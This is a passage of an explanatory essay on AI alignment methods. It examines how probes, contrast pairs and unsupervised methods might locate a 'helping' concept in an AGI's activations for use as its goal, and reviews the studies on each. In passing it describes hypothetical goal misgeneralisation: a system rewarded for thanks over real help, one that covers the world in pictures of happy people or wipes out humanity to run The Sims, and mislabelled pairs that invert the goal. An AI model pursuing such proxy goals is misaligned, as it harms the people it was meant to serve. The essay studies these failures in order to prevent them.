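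Verbs are harder to learn by watching than nouns. In 1999 Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and colleagues showed adults silent clips of mothers talking to their small children, with a beep wherever the mother had used a particular word. After several clips for each word, the adults identified about 45% of the nouns but only 15% of the verbs. They did much better on verbs when they also knew the other words in the sentence, which supports Herd's view that surrounding words do a lot to determine a word's meaning. The meaning of "help" depends on what somebody is trying to do, so a system would probably learn much of it from sentences.

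Hearing varied uses of "rabbit" doesn't explain why children never seem to take it to mean rabbit parts. Psychologists such as Ellen Markman have argued that children start out assuming that a new word names a whole object. A brain-like AGI might not share that assumption, which wouldn't be much use for learning "helping" anyway, since helping isn't an object. A later section covers the more general problem that examples never fully determine a concept.

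### Recordings that separate the word from the thing

The programmers can at least choose recordings in which the word and the thing occur separately. For example, in "a helping of potatoes", "helping" has the same sound and spelling but a different meaning. The table gives invented scores for one candidate direction on four recordings.

| Recording | Word | Speaking | Idea | Instance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
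| A menu offers "a second helping of potatoes" | yes | no | no | no | 4 |
| A diner says "that was a big helping" | yes | yes | no | no | 5 |
| A woman says that her brother "gave us a hand with the move" | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| In a silent film, a man carries his neighbour's shopping upstairs | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |

If the contributions are additive, the programmers can work out each one. The word contributes 4, so speaking contributes 5 − 4 = 1. The idea then contributes 3 − 1 = 2, and the instance 3 − 2 = 1. When a character says "I'm helping her" while carrying the shopping, the direction scores 4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8, half of it from the word. A direction like this would be a poor choice of goal, although it would look excellent on the videos Byrnes describes.

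Real contributions may not add up so neatly. The Stroop test shows that practised readers can't easily keep a word's meaning from affecting them, so the menu might bring a little of the idea to mind. Subtracting the menu recording would then remove some of what the programmers want to keep. The problem is worse with a grammar lesson. A teacher explaining that "help him move" and "help him to move" are both correct is talking about the word, but anyone following the lesson also thinks of somebody moving house.

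Synonyms for "help" change the sound and spelling while keeping most of the idea. "Assist" and "lend a hand" each have their own tone, but the programmers can look for what the recordings have in common. Translations can change the sound and spelling more, provided they look different enough from the English word, as Finnish "auttaa" does but German "helfen" does not. Translations also divide up the meaning differently. A drowning English speaker shouts "Help!", while a French speaker may shout "Au secours!", which is closer to a call for rescue.

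CLIP illustrates two problems that such tests can face. One of its neurons responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", so it seems to track a meaning that several languages share. But Goh and colleagues found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning, even though it could recognise writing as Arabic or Chinese. If a "helping" direction fails to respond to an Arabic sentence, the reason may be that the system doesn't understand Arabic. The team also found neurons that seem to group concepts by spelling, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The programmers should therefore also test words such as "kelp", which look like "help" but are unrelated in meaning.

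They could also borrow Hufe and colleagues' method, switching off the components that carry written or spoken words before playing the silent film again. If the candidate is still active, it doesn't depend on those components. Tools that describe activations in words, which a later section covers, can't replace this check, because "helping" in their output might refer only to the word.

### Videos and the real world

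The silent film shows help without using the word, but the neighbour is an actor and the shopping bags may be empty, so perhaps nobody in it needed help. Byrnes notes that the system may need training in a robot body to understand that videos aren't real. That training could be slow and expensive, and developers who skipped it might get ahead.

A commenter on Byrnes's work warned that without that understanding, a system might link "happiness" to pictures of happy people and then cover the world in such pictures. Byrnes has imagined a system that wipes out humanity and runs an endless game of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated people, because the game fits its idea of human flourishing better than anything it could do with real people.

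Even if a system can distinguish acting from real help, its "helping" pattern could still be fully active when it watches actors, just as people cry at films they know to be fiction. The programmers could test this by showing the system the same footage twice, presented once as a drama and once as a live feed from a security camera, and checking whether the pattern responds more strongly to the live feed.

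But they can't require the pattern to be active only for real events, because the system judges plans by imagining them, before any of the help has happened. The pattern has to be active when the system imagines carrying a neighbour's shopping upstairs, and much less active when it imagines paying two actors to perform the scene.

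## Training a detector on labelled examples

Programmers could also label scenes themselves instead of relying on the word "helping". They would show the system thousands of scenes, mark each one yes or no for helping, and train a probe to predict their answers from the system's activations. The probe's weights would then be the candidate pattern, whereas earlier sections used probes to check what information a network contains.

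### From labels to a score

Most probes are linear. They weight and add the numbers in the activation, as a direction does, and then add a constant, b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The standard way to choose the weights is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability that the answer is yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training adjusts the weights so that scenes marked yes get high probabilities and scenes marked no get low ones. Training usually also penalises large weights, which would otherwise grow without limit whenever the probe can separate the examples perfectly.

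Suppose the programmers label only two scenes in the toy network, the nurse (yes) and the empty car park (no). Their activations differ by (4, 4, −2), and logistic regression gives weights in the same proportions. With a suitable penalty, the weights are (0.4, 0.4, −0.2) and the constant is −1.2.

| Scene | Activation | Score | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse helps a patient, who thanks her | (4, 4, 1) | 1.8 | 86% |
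| An empty car park | (0, 0, 3) | −1.8 | 14% |
| A stranger secretly pays off a family's debt | (4, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 55% |
| A man accepts thanks for work he did not do | (0, 4, 2) | 0 | 50% |

The probe classifies both labelled scenes correctly. It weights thanks and help equally because the labels don't distinguish between them. The secret gift scores slightly higher than the undeserved thanks only because of the third number, which is unrelated to thanks or help.

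An activation can contain thousands of numbers, often far more than there are labelled examples, so a probe can nearly always find some combination of those numbers that fits the labels. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on an image model, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without for each probe. Every probe classified all its training pictures correctly. Researchers therefore judge a probe on held-out examples, which were not used to train it.

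A common measure of a detector is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If two scenes of helping score 4 and 2, and three other scenes score 3, 1 and 0, the helping scene scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of cutoff between yes and no doesn't affect it.

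### Byrnes's labelled videos

Byrnes has suggested building something like a probe into the AGI itself. He calls it a thought assessor, a trained component that scores each thought on one quality, such as "this involves being helpful". He thinks the human brain has similar components, such as one that learns to predict from a thought whether the body should start salivating. The designers of an AGI could choose which qualities its thought assessors score.

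To train an assessor for human flourishing, people would go through YouTube videos second by second and label the moments that show a good example of flourishing, the moments when someone says "human flourishing", or both. The system would watch the videos while the labels trained the assessor. Its designers would then release the system and reward each of its thoughts in proportion to how strongly that thought activated the assessor. Byrnes called this a lousy method that might work with much more thought.

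This differs from Byrnes's 2023 plan, in which programmers choose a pattern, check it and then edit its valence. Here training sets the weights and the assessor's score becomes the reward, so any mistake in the weights becomes part of the system's goals. Byrnes expected the assessor to link most strongly to the system's concept of human flourishing, if it had one, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom.

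Those extra links might do little harm, since a flourishing life usually includes all three. They are more of a problem for helping, because an assessor for helping could link to being thanked, obeying and pleasing, which can each happen without making anyone better off. Labelling the spoken words as positive directly trains the assessor to respond to speech about the concept, which is another unwanted link.

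A reader objected that after release nobody could tell whether the assessor was generalising wrongly, and Byrnes agreed. He suggested freezing the assessors before release, perhaps returning to labelled videos occasionally so that they keep up with the changing world model. He also proposed adding about 30,000 assessors that don't affect reward, one for every word in the dictionary, so that programmers can see roughly what the system is thinking about. They could then at least notice if the output of the "thanks" assessor rose whenever that of the "helping" assessor did.

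### Early checks on probes

Researchers were using labelled examples to find concepts in image models well before anyone proposed using such concepts as goals. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as "striped", from random pictures. They called the resulting direction a concept activation vector. The concept did not have to be one of the network's output categories, and 30 pictures from a search engine were sometimes enough.

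Training on random pictures also produces a direction, so the team repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded vectors that gave inconsistent results. This filters out chance results, but a vector can still pick up features that merely correlate with the concept, because those appear in every run. For example, when the team ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits.

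A variant of their method deals better with correlates. To separate stripes from other textures, they trained the classifier on striped pictures against dotted and meshed ones instead of random ones. For helping, one could similarly train it on scenes of helping against scenes of obeying, pleasing and thanking.

A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

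A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Byrnes's programmers could run a similar check by giving every YouTube channel a random label. If an assessor learned those labels almost as easily as the labels for helping, it might be recognising channels rather than helping.

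*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it is always the same part of speech, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control also concerns only probes that learn their weights from the data researchers judge them on. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) instead computes directions as the difference between two averages on separate examples, and compares them with random directions as well as random labels.

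Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, says high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property. This claim is too strong when the target has a close correlate. For example, the target might be helping, while the activations clearly encode being thanked. A probe that reads thanks could then do very well on labels for helping and badly on random labels, which would make it highly selective even though it detects the wrong concept.

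### Two scores with the same ranking

A perfect AUROC doesn't rule this out either. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof, applied here to helping. Let T be 1 if someone helps and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if someone receives thanks and 0 if not. Klein calls a possible correlate like N a nuisance. The proof uses two probes, one with score T and the other with score T + 0.5N.

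| Case | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with thanks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Help without thanks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thanks without help | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second score is at least 1 for every case of helping and at most 0.5 for every other case. Both scores therefore rank all cases of helping above all other cases, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding thanks while changing nothing else raises the second score by 0.5 and leaves the first unchanged.

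This matters much more when the score is used as a goal than when it is used as a detector. If rewards add up, thanks from three people who received no help score 1.5 in total on the second score, more than one secret act of help. The designers could give a fixed reward for any score of at least 1, and Byrnes suggests thresholds of this sort for combining several assessors. That would work in these four cases. But if help comes in degrees, doing half a job and being thanked scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as doing the whole job in secret.

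Thanks can outweigh help in a probe's score without lowering AUROC much. Suppose nine in ten scenes of helping include thanks, and only one in ten of the other scenes do. If the score is T + 2N, where T is 1 for help and N is 1 for thanks, a scene with thanks but no help scores 2 and a scene with help but no thanks scores 1, so the probe ranks them in the wrong order. But only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of random comparisons between a helping scene and another scene involve that pair, so the AUROC is 0.99. Even a probe that detects only thanks gets 0.90, because it ranks the helping scene higher in 81% of comparisons and ties in another 18%, with each tie counting as half.

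### Horses and pastures

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for this problem in ResNet50, a widely used image model. For a concept such as "horse", they trained a probe and collected pictures without a horse that it wrongly classified as having one. They then trained a second probe without any pictures of horses, using the misclassified pictures as its positive examples.

Averaged over the 148 objects, these second probes were right 74% of the time on held-out pictures, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with a similarity of 0.62 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two different objects from the same room.

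The researchers then replaced the background of each test picture with a random image that did not contain the object. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from about 83% to 55%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the pasted pictures were unusual inputs for the network, but other tests also suggested that the probes used the background. The direction for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on the top corners of the picture, perhaps because it was detecting sky.

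The ordinary probes had still learned something about their objects. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for most unrelated categories. So the probes' directions were mixtures, much like T + 0.5N.

Probes also trained on outlines of the object did better on the random backgrounds, reaching 59% accuracy, or 61% in a version that ignored the object's position. But they scored only 63% and 73% respectively on ordinary pictures, so a programmer who chose by that score would have rejected the probes that relied least on the background. Outlines also don't work for the concept of helping, because nobody can outline the help in a picture of a nurse and a patient.

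More examples improved the logistic probes but not the directions computed, as in the emotion study of Claude, by subtracting one average from another. If 99 of 100 scenes of someone helping include thanks, the one exception barely changes the average, however informative it is. Logistic regression can give that exception more influence, because it adjusts the weights most for the examples it gets wrong.

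### Changing only the nuisance

Random backgrounds change many things at once, whereas Klein's main experiments change one named nuisance in a text and keep the target fixed. This makes it possible to measure how much of a probe's score comes from that nuisance.

The experiments cover four combinations of target and nuisance. In restaurant reviews, the target is whether the reviewer liked the service and the nuisance is whether they liked the food. In short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is gender. The other two combinations use Amazon reviews, where the target is a negative opinion. The nuisance is negation (words such as "not" and "never") in one and the first person (words such as "I" and "my") in the other.

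For every combination, Klein trained 70 standard probes on activations from each of two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in the layer they read and the method used to set their weights. In the strongly correlated training data, the nuisance matched the target in nine texts out of ten. For example, nine in ten reviews that praised the service also praised the food. In the decorrelated data, praise for the food was equally common whatever the reviewer thought of the service.

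Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others. One edit turned "doesn't work" into "fails", which removes the negation but keeps the complaint. The same language model and a second one judged each edit, and Klein's main results use only the edits that both accepted. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score when an edit flips the nuisance, divided by the gap between the probe's average scores for the two target classes. It is 0 for the score T and 0.5 for T + 0.5N. In the table of results for Qwen, the correlated column covers probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, and the decorrelated column covers those within 0.01 of the best AUROC.

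| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC, correlated training | Sensitivity, correlated training | Sensitivity, decorrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.28 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | within ±0.08 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | within ±0.08 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | within ±0.08 |

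In the worst case among the restaurant reviews, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Among the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes were statistically equivalent to the best in accuracy, yet some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. Gemma's results were similar, with equally accurate probes having sensitivities from 0.25 to 0.63 on the restaurant reviews. Negation was the exception, since all the accurate probes were only weakly sensitive to it.

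Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably reduce nuisance sensitivity. Among the competitive probes, the correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the combination. Checking that the score responds to the target doesn't rule out nuisance sensitivity either. On the restaurant reviews, every accurate probe responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, but sensitivity to food ranged from close to zero to 0.89. A "helping" probe could likewise pass every test in which somebody adds or removes help and still respond strongly to thanks.

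### Where the sensitivity comes from

The Amazon reviews show that most of the systematic effect comes from the probe's training data. When Klein made negation and the first person equally correlated with the target in training, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. If probes picked up whatever naturally goes with the target, they should have relied more on negation, which in ordinary reviews is about twice as common in negative opinions as in positive ones, while the first person is equally common in both.

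Decorrelated training removed most of the systematic effect in all four cases. This is encouraging for programmers, who can't change how often help and thanks occur together in the world but can choose which scenes to label. The food edits still moved individual service scores in both directions, typically by 0.25, although these shifts largely cancelled out to an average of 0.07. Placebo edits moved the scores by only 0.06, but they also changed the text less.

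Part of the remaining sensitivity may come from the network itself. In the restaurant data, the directions for liking the service and liking the food had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. When two concepts have overlapping directions, a probe for one tends to pick up some of the other, even when trained on perfectly balanced examples. In a simulation, Klein found that increasing this overlap raised nuisance sensitivity by more than 0.8 while changing the AUROC of standard probes by at most 0.03. If a world model stores helping and being thanked in overlapping directions, better labels alone may not separate them.

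Programmers who have also labelled the nuisance can measure each probe's AUROC on only the cases where target and nuisance disagree, such as secret help and undeserved thanks, and choose the probe with the highest score. They can also estimate how activations differ between thanked and unthanked scenes of the same kind, and remove that difference from the activations before training the probe. When Klein combined the two methods, Qwen's average sensitivity fell from 0.69 to 0.34 on the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 on the biographies. Average AUROC fell by at most 0.007.

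Another experiment in Klein's appendix shows why probes should be tested separately on cases where the target and the nuisance disagree. The target was whether an online comment was toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two were strongly correlated in the training data, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. But they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither, the same mistake that T + 2N makes with thanks. Most edits in this experiment failed the judges' checks, but the ranking result doesn't depend on the edits.

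### How far Klein's results go

Each of these experiments tests one named nuisance variable. A probe that ignores gender might still respond to the name of a hospital, and nobody would know without testing for it. Klein therefore treats passing such a test as necessary but not sufficient to show that a score measures its concept.

The edits are another weakness. Only 86 of the 210 food edits passed both judges, whose agreement was poor to moderate. The sensitivities of Qwen's accurate probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on the filtered set and from 0.61 to 1.15 on the full set. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged 12–22% of them faulty, often because they changed the strength of the opinion. For example, changing "one-of-a-kind" to "not ordinary" adds a negation but also weakens the praise. The rankings of the probes hardly changed under different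 filters, so the finding that equally accurate probes differ is more reliable than any single figure.

Both language models are small by current standards, and all the probes were linear. Klein also measured what a score responds to in a text, but not whether the model uses that information, which a later section discusses. These limits don't affect the argument about T + 0.5N, which is arithmetic and would apply to any AGI with a detector trained on labels. But such a detector could respond to thanks much more or less strongly in a brain-like system.

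### Looking for concepts without labels

An alternative is to split the activations into features first, then look for helping among them. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is trained without labels, so the programmers' tendency to label help that was thanked does not affect it. It might separate help from thanks because the two sometimes occur apart.

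In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with probes. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and made positive sentiment and science increasingly correlated in the training data. They then tested on sentences where the concepts were uncorrelated, using the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

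Probes recovered the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9, usually by a wide margin. Their performance held steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then declined, and fell sharply beyond 0.9. This fits Klein's results reasonably well. Matching in nine texts out of ten amounts to a correlation of 0.8, and matching in seven out of ten amounts to 0.4. At 0.4, Klein's accurate probes had much lower sensitivities. If help and thanks are only moderately correlated in the labelled scenes, a probe may be enough on its own.

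One kind of autoencoder kept its performance even when the two concepts were completely correlated. It learns from the differences between pairs of activations, which is similar to using matched cases, described in the next section. It still performed worse overall than probes at most levels of correlation. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people who already know which concept they want, as Byrnes's programmers do, should use a supervised method.

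Most of the autoencoders' features responded to only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over several features. It generally took about ten features to recover most of a concept. Programmers who found one feature for helping might therefore have found only part of the concept, and would need labelled examples to recognise the rest.

Features that responded to a single concept could also affect others. When the team artificially strengthened the feature most associated with one concept, the model's internal signs of several unrelated concepts often changed. Raising a feature's valence is a different intervention from strengthening it, but knowing that a feature responds only to help in the input is not enough to predict what an intervention on it will do. The sentences came from templates and had only four labelled concepts, so the data don't show how often these side effects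 would occur with a concept as varied as helping.

### Choosing which scenes to label

High accuracy on held-out scenes shows that the activations contain information that predicts the programmers' labels, and that a weighted sum can extract it. This accuracy applies to scenes like the ones they labelled. It doesn't show which of several correlated things the probe detects, or how high its score will go when a system searches for plans that raise it. Testing on more scenes of the same kind makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't answer either question.

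Suppose that half of 1,000 held-out scenes show someone helping, and that thanks appear in 90% of the scenes with help and are absent from 90% of those without it. That leaves 50 scenes with help but no thanks, and 50 with thanks but no help. These 100 scenes are the most informative about whether the probe has learned to detect help or thanks, but an overall AUROC gives them very little weight. Programmers would do better to report results on them separately and collect many more.

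The programmers could train on equal numbers of all four combinations of helping and thanks, and also label other properties related to helping, such as obedience and pleasing. Each new yes-or-no property doubles the number of combinations, so these four make 16, and helping plus ten nuisance properties would make 2,048. Some combinations would be hard to find on YouTube because people rarely film help they give in secret. The programmers could write or stage the missing scenes, ideally as matched pairs that differ only in whether someone helps.

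## Comparing cases that differ only in the concept

A contrast set is a collection of matched cases that differ in the target concept and, ideally, in nothing else. In one case, a nurse changes a patient's bandage. In its partner, the same nurse stands at the same bed and straightens the curtains. Programmers record the system's activation on each case, subtract one from the other, and average the results over all n pairs:

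d = (1/n) × Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the version of pair i with the concept, and hᵢ⁻ for the version without it. Researchers call the resulting direction, d, the difference of means, because it equals the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it. The emotion study of Claude used a similar subtraction, but compared stories about one emotion with stories about all the emotions.

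Pairing helps because it forces the designer to give both sides the same people, places and topics, not because it changes the arithmetic.

### What cancels and what stays

Suppose the three numbers in a toy activation stand for help, thanks and topic. In one scene, a woman carries her neighbour's shopping and he thanks her. In its partner, she walks past and he says nothing. Both scenes take place in the street, which has a topic value of 0.4:

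(1, 1, 0.4) − (0, 0, 0.4) = (1, 1, 0)

Comparing the two scenes cancels out the topic, which is the same in both, but not the thanks, which changed along with the help. Adding more pairs in which help and thanks change together would not remove it.

For a second pair, a man secretly finishes a colleague's report and gets no thanks. In its partner, he does nothing and the colleague thanks him by mistake. Both scenes take place in an office, with a topic value of 0.7:

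(1, 0, 0.7) − (0, 1, 0.7) = (1, −1, 0)

The average of (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) is (1, 0, 0), a direction for help alone.

This works only if the two kinds of pair are equally common. If there are nine of the first kind for every one of the second, the average is (1, 0.8, 0). If all the pairs are of the second kind, the average is (1, −1, 0), and a system that valued that direction would rate a plan lower if it involved gratitude.

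A contrast set separates the concept only from the things its designer thought to vary or hold fixed. Suppose the activation has a fourth number for whether anyone asked for the help, which is 1 in both helping scenes and 0 in both partners. The average is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and the designer has no reason to notice that it also includes whether help was requested.

### Writing the pairs

Researchers now often have language models write the pairs. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, envy, investigation and democracy. They took 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg books and had GPT-4o imitate the structure of each passage twice, once with the concept and once without. In one passage, Miss Anstice says firmly that she wants the girls to understand something. In the version with ambition, a man confidently announces that he aims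 to reach a million followers. In the version without it, a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something.

To check that GPT-4o had written what they asked for, the team had it label every passage again from a definition of the concept. They refined the labeling prompt until its labels matched people's more than 90% of the time on at least 360 passages. They kept a pair only if its two halves received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 passages per concept.

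Even pairs built this carefully can differ in vocabulary. A probe for ambition was right about 92% of the time at the last layer of Llama-3-8B. But a probe on the average of the model's fixed word vectors was right 87% of the time, so much of the contrast was in the choice of words.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts. Fourteen language models wrote the pairs, and a pair stayed in the set only if several models agreed on its labels. When 31 people checked a sample of 180 pairs, they clearly approved only 119. None of the ten pairs they checked for moral valence (how good or bad an act is) passed, because the half of each pair that should have described a neutral act described a bad one. The pairs for causation and deception often had the same fault.

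Henry points out that automated scores can't detect this mistake, because a probe separates opposites well. If every example of helping were paired with an example of harm, the resulting direction could run from harm through indifference to help. A system that valued this direction might gain as much from giving up a harmful plan as from helping someone in need.

In the same collection, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (secretly taking data out of a system) also had their labels the wrong way round. If all the pairs differ by the same amount, the average difference is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct direction, so it points the opposite way. Henry corrected the labels and repeated the analysis. The same mistake in a set of pairs for helping could give a system the goal of not helping.

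All fourteen writers were language models, and Henry acknowledges that the pairs could capture how such models write a contrast rather than the concept. For example, models might write about help in a warmer tone than they use for the partner scenes. Agreement among several models would not reveal this habit if they all shared it. Henry describes a test using pairs written by people, but has not run it.

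Software can also look for difficult partners. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built an AI agent that looks up texts with similar activations, guesses what concept they share, and computes a difference of means. It can also write new texts that match the originals on the surface but lack the suspected concept. Their tests included "hard negatives", which are texts on the right topic that lack the concept, such as code that handles data but never mentions the data format in question. For the concept of helping, a hard negative could be a scene with a nurse, a patient and a bandage in which nobody helps anyone.

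The programmers also have to choose which layer to take the direction from. Henry compared directions at the start and end of each stretch of layers in which a concept takes shape. The average similarity between the two directions was 0.285 across 29 models. In most of the models Henry checked, directions computed from two halves of the same set of pairs at a single layer had a similarity of about 0.97, so sampling error explains little of the change between layers. Later directions captured the concept better, but a control experiment suggested that this was only because they came from deeper in the network.

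### The same concept in different words

Even a perfectly stable direction can depend on how the designer phrased the contrast. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tests this with directions that distinguish evaluation from ordinary use. Its author, Valentin Noël, wrote six phrasings that announce an evaluation and six that suggest ordinary use, and put them around identical tasks. Each pairing of the two kinds gave one direction, making 36 for each of ten open models.

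When Noël kept the wording the same and split the tasks into two halves, the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. The direction from a single task had a similarity of 0.99 to the direction from the full set. Programmers who wrote ten thousand pairs of the form "Anna helped Ben" and "Anna did not help Ben" could therefore get almost the same direction each time they resampled the pairs, but a quite different one from other sentences about helping.

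Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation between size and how well a direction detected evaluations also depended on the wording, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two published studies had disagreed about whether this correlation was positive or negative, and Noël reproduced both signs by changing the wording.

A classifier that only counted words could also separate the test prompts, with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high score on them is weak evidence about the model's internal concepts. The results show that one prompt is a poor way to find a concept of evaluation, but Noël does not claim that models lack one.

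Noël estimates, on fairly generous assumptions, that comparing models reliably takes about nine or ten wordings. Programmers with only one system have a different task, but they should also vary the wording before adding more pairs. About 27% of the variation in Noël's directions was common to all the wordings. Averaging over many wordings would strengthen that common part, which may still include any habits the writer repeated in every wording.

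### Contrast without labels

In all these methods, somebody has to decide which half of a pair contains the concept. That will be hard when a plan is too complicated for people to judge. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search to avoid this step. The method looks for what a model treats as true without being given any answers.

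The researchers gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They subtracted the average activation for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". This removes most of the difference between the two words. They then trained a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

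L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also meet that condition, so the second term is included to push one of the probabilities toward 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give L = (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give L = 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves L unchanged, so someone still has to work out whether a high output means "true" or "false".

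Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. The method also withstood some misleading prompts. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search stayed above 80%.

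Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, objected that nothing in this formula is specific to truth. Suppose the question is whether a scene shows someone helping, and a probe responds only to whether the scene takes place in a hospital. For hospital scenes it gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" 0, and for all other scenes the reverse. Both terms are then zero, the best possible result. The same construction works for any yes-or-no feature, so the formula gives no basis for choosing a probe for helping over one for hospitals.

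This proof shows only that such probes are possible, and training may not find them, so the team also ran experiments. In one, they asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that also use no labels fell to chance accuracy in classifying the reviews. The simpler methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained information about the reviews, but the added word was more prominent.

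In a more realistic version, the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the one in the review. In scenes about helping, the equivalent would be a patient who says they feel much better.

Later work has made the method more reliable but has not solved this problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) replaces training with a direct calculation that performs about as well and does not depend on a random starting point. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, so that a feature such as "Banana" has less effect.

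Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on less convenient data. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points when a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2. On political statements, nearly every method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even with a prompt about accuracy. A few variations on normalising by cluster did not change the team's overall conclusion.

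I would not use contrast without labels to choose a goal. It could still help check a contrast set, because it tends to find whatever differs most prominently between the versions. If it sorted the scenes by whether the recipient was pleased, the programmers would know to balance that correlate next.

### What happened with truth

Researchers have studied truth in this way more than any other concept. Simple facts are much easier to check than whether someone has helped. Early probes for truth did well on ordinary statements, but the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some failed when a statement contained the word "not".

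In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest how this can happen. A model might represent both truth and how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. These two features are correlated in simple statements, but adding "not" reverses the correlation. The values in this table are idealised.

| Statement | True | Closely associated |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
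| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 |

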